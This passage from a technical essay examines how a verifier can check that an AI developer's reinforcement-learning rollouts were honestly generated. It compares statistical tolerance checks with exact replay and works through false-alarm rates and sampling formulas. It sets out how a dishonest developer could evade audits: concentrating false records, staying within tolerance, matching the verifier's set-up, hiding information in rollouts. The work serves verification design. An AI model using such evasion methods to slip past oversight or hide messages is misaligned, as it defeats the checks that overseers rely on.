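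Some of these large gaps probably come from the top-p filter. If rounding makes the developer's filter remove a token with a very high noise value, the verifier may pick that token by a wide margin. Routing changes in a mixture-of-experts model can also produce large gaps. A near-tie rule would need to make exceptions for both cases or allow a few large gaps per rollout, and allowing a few would make it a statistical rule.

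### False alarms

A verifier who uses a statistical threshold chooses what fraction of honest batches will fail. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, auditing 10,000 honest batches will produce about 100 false alarms. If there are also 10 dishonest batches and all of them fail, only 10 of the roughly 110 alarms are real. A developer accused on the basis of a single alarm could fairly reply that most alarms are false.

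A rate of one in 10,000 would leave about one false alarm, but the verifier would need to know how benign noise behaves in very rare cases. *DiFR* collected about 630,000 tokens from most of its honest set-ups for Qwen3-30B-A3B, or roughly 630 separate batches of 1,000 tokens, which is too few to measure a one-in-10,000 event directly. Lowering the false-alarm rate also lets more dishonest batches pass.

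Nguyen and colleagues face the same trade-off in their scheme for checking training runs. They calibrated its statistical test to a false-positive limit of 5%, and the whole scheme rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. Their users can tolerate this because a scientist whose run fails can submit another, but a state wrongly accused of breaking an agreement has no such easy remedy.

The verifier therefore needs a second, stricter replay for the batches that fail, using the developer's chip, software and batch sizes so that an honest batch matches exactly. Repeating the first test on the same machine would probably give the same score, since most inference kernels are deterministic. In the example above, the verifier would have to run the stricter replay for only 110 batches. The developer would still have to record the conditions for all 10,000, because it can't know in advance which ones will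 fail.

If the verifier cannot match the conditions, it can compare smaller pieces of the computation. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for settling disputes between parties with different chips. It narrows the disagreement to a single operation, as Arun and colleagues' procedure does for exactly reproducible runs. Instead of comparing hashes, the parties look in each round for the first part of the model whose outputs differ by more than hardware differences would explain. With eight parts per round, they could search 4,096 operations in four rounds. Once they reach a single operation, both parties agree on its inputs, so rounding errors from earlier operations no longer matter and the tolerance can be much tighter than for a whole model.

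Yao and colleagues set their tolerances by measuring the differences between four types of GPU. For transformers, these tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst case that the rules of floating-point arithmetic allow. No honest run failed and none of their attacks succeeded, even with tolerances three times as wide. With the worst-case limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. However, the tests used FP32, while rollout engines commonly use BF16. The procedure also relies on a committee with an honest majority to apply the tighter tolerances, and two rival states might not agree on its members.

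### How many rollouts to check

Suppose a share p of the developer's records is false and the verifier checks k of them, chosen at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In Cankaya's example, the developer misreports 0.1% of its records and the verifier checks 3,200, so the verifier has a 0.96 probability of detecting the misreporting. The total number of records hardly affects this probability as long as it is far larger than the number of checks. If the developer misreports a fraction p of its records, the verifier needs about 3/p checks for 95% confidence.

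A small share can still be a large number of rollouts. In a run with 1,000 steps and 1,024 rollouts per step, 0.1% is about 1,000 rollouts. If the developer needed only 100 false rollouts, 3,200 checks would have only a 27% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about 31,000 checks for 95% confidence. *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that a cheater's best strategy is to concentrate its changes in as few places as possible.

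If the verifier draws whole batches, the developer can also make false records harder to find by concentrating them in a few batches. Cankaya's 3,200 records are 50 batches of 64 sequences. If 0.1% of the developer's batches contain only false records and the rest contain none, the verifier has only 50 independent draws, and the probability of finding a false record drops from 96% to about 5%. The verifier should therefore draw one sequence from each of 3,200 different batches. An emulator could compute each sequence by itself if it were given the order of addition used at the original batch size. On real chips with ordinary kernels, the verifier would have to run a full batch for each sequence, which takes about 64 times as much computation as checking 50 whole batches.

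The formula also holds only if the developer commits to its records before learning which ones the verifier will check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends checking only after the whole run is over, because checks during training can reveal how often and where the verifier looks. In reinforcement learning, waiting means storing the weights from every step that the verifier might choose. Nguyen and colleagues save storage by drawing the sample after each pass through the data, but they note that if the total number of draws is fixed, a developer who knows it can tell when the last check is over. The verifier could avoid this by deciding at random after every step whether to check it, with no fixed total.

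Most importantly for a tolerant verifier, the formula assumes that every false record fails when checked. If a false record fails only with probability q, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − pq)^k.

In Cankaya's example, detection falls from 96% to 80% if q is 0.5, to 27% if q is 0.1, and to 3% if q is 0.01. If the developer keeps its deviations within the tolerance, its false records may fail no more often than honest ones, in which case checking more records raises more alarms without adding evidence.

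*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which the verifier picks one artificial neuron at random and recomputes its value from its inputs. If the provider has used a different model, most discrepancies appear in the late layers, so a check in an early layer will probably pass. To address this, the verifier instead follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks a neuron in every layer.

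Anchuri and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee than a full cryptographic proof gives because their method produces evidence in milliseconds instead of minutes. They recommend it for repeated audits and for providers who face penalties if caught. The same reasoning could justify checking only a sample of rollouts, but a penalty deters cheating only if a failed check is convincing. If there were 100 false alarms for every 10 real ones, the verifier could hardly impose a penalty without a second replay.

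### The freedom that remains

If the verifier accepts a rollout when up to 2% of its tokens differ from the replay, the developer could replace about 200 tokens in a 10,000-token rollout. The verifier can't set this limit below the number of differences in honest runs without rejecting some of them. The table gives estimates of that number, based on the standard deviations that *DiFR* reports for token agreement under a shared seed.

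| Honest runs that the verifier must accept | Tokens that differ | Open positions in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same chip and engine as the verifier | about 0.1% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, all tested set-ups | 0.6% to 0.8% | 60 to 80 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on one A100, verifier on an H200 | 2.6% | 260 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face, verifier using vLLM | 4.6% | 460 |

In an honest run, benign noise uses up much of this allowance. A dishonest developer could avoid the noise by using the same chip and software as the verifier, leaving the whole allowance for deliberate changes. *DiFR*'s method flags only batches that differ more than expected, so it would not flag unusually close agreement. This is fair to honest providers who happen to use the same set-up as the verifier.

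Most positions in a rollout have only one plausible token, but in *DiFR*'s tests, using the wrong seed changed 15 to 24% of tokens. At that rate, a developer could choose a different token at 1,500 to 2,400 positions in a 10,000-token rollout. Changing even one early token may change the whole response, and if the model continues honestly from there, re-scoring finds only one mismatch. A developer could use this freedom to hide information in rollouts or bias the training data.

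Limiting the size of each difference would help, but a near-tie rule that doesn't also limit the number of differences could be more permissive than the 2% rule. The limits that Chu and colleagues needed to cover every honest change included about 4.9% to 49.5% of positions. A verifier could require both that few tokens differ and that most of the differences are small. A statistical average enforces this only loosely, because the developer can replace many small gaps with a few large ones without changing the average.

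### Does this freedom matter for training?

Rounding-sized differences between the inference engine and the trainer have caused training runs to collapse, so a verifier can't assume that small differences are harmless. Those differences arose throughout the run, and some probably pushed training in a consistent direction. Random token changes matter less, because each changed response is roughly another honest sample from the same model. But a developer who chooses the changes can make them all favour the same outcome. If the tolerance left the choice of token open at 200 positions in each of a million rollouts, the developer would have about 200 million opportunities to do this.

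Experiments with deliberate changes are somewhat reassuring. *Trusting What You Cannot See* found that successful attacks on a model's weights needed changes orders of magnitude larger than the errors from repeating the training computation in BF16. For inference, it found BF16 errors too large for a meaningful guarantee, while FP32 left a clear safety margin. Yao and colleagues found that small deviations in many operations did not naturally add up to a wrong answer.

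None of these experiments tested small, deliberate changes to rollouts over hundreds of reinforcement-learning steps. The attacks on weights changed the model directly, and Yao and colleagues studied individual results instead of a training process in which each step's output feeds into the next. Until someone tests this, a verifier who worries about deliberate manipulation should not assume that the freedom a tolerance allows is harmless just because each change is small.

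### Statistical or exact checking

*DiFR* expects statistical checks to remain necessary because providers use several kinds of GPU, different inference software and custom kernels. It accepts that a verifier could just compare the results if everyone used the same hardware and software with deterministic kernels. Cankaya is concerned with a developer that complies only when detection is likely, and objects that a statistical check can limit hidden deviations but never rule them out. Cankaya writes that exact replay "removes any plausible deniability" about the numbers.

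The argument from mixed hardware is strongest for a customer comparing several companies, or for a network of volunteers with different GPUs. It is weaker for a developer training a model in its own data centre. Even if the data centre contains several kinds of chip, the developer can record which one generated each rollout. That record helps only if the verifier has the same chips or can emulate them, and existing emulators are still too limited.

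Both approaches require access to the weights, which a leading developer will want to keep secret. Exact replay also requires any custom kernels the developer used. The developer could let a sealed facility run these kernels without showing them to the verifier, but the replay would then repeat any undeclared change in them. A statistical check can use software that the verifier wrote or trusts, so it provides more independent evidence about what the model should have produced.

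*DiFR* also suggests an easier way to set the threshold. The verifier makes a small change on its own machine, such as compressing the key-value cache to 8 bits, and treats the resulting differences as acceptable. This avoids testing every chip the developer might use, but it also allows the developer to make that change or any other with a similar effect. A customer may not mind this, but a verifier looking for undeclared changes probably would.

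Exact replay requires more cooperation from the developer. One wrong batch size in the log can make an honest rollout fail, so a dishonest developer could still blame a mismatch on poor record-keeping, though no longer on rounding. The record-keeping excuse is easier to limit, because an agreement can require complete logs and treat repeated gaps as violations. The agreement should also specify how batch sizes are chosen, so that the developer can't use them to influence which tokens are sampled.

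A verifier can combine the two approaches by applying a statistical check to many rollouts and exact replay to every batch that fails. It should also replay a random sample of the rollouts that passed, because a deviation designed to stay within the tolerance would otherwise never reach the exact check. Replaying about 3,000 of these would give a 95% chance of catching a developer who had falsified 0.1% of the rollouts that passed, if each false record changes at least one bit.

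With this second check in place, the statistical tolerance can be as wide as needed to accept rollouts from honest hardware, since it mainly serves to find large deviations with little compute. If exact replay is impossible, the verifier has to accept whatever freedom the tolerance leaves. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, requiring the same chip and engine would cut that freedom from about 260 open positions per rollout to about 10.
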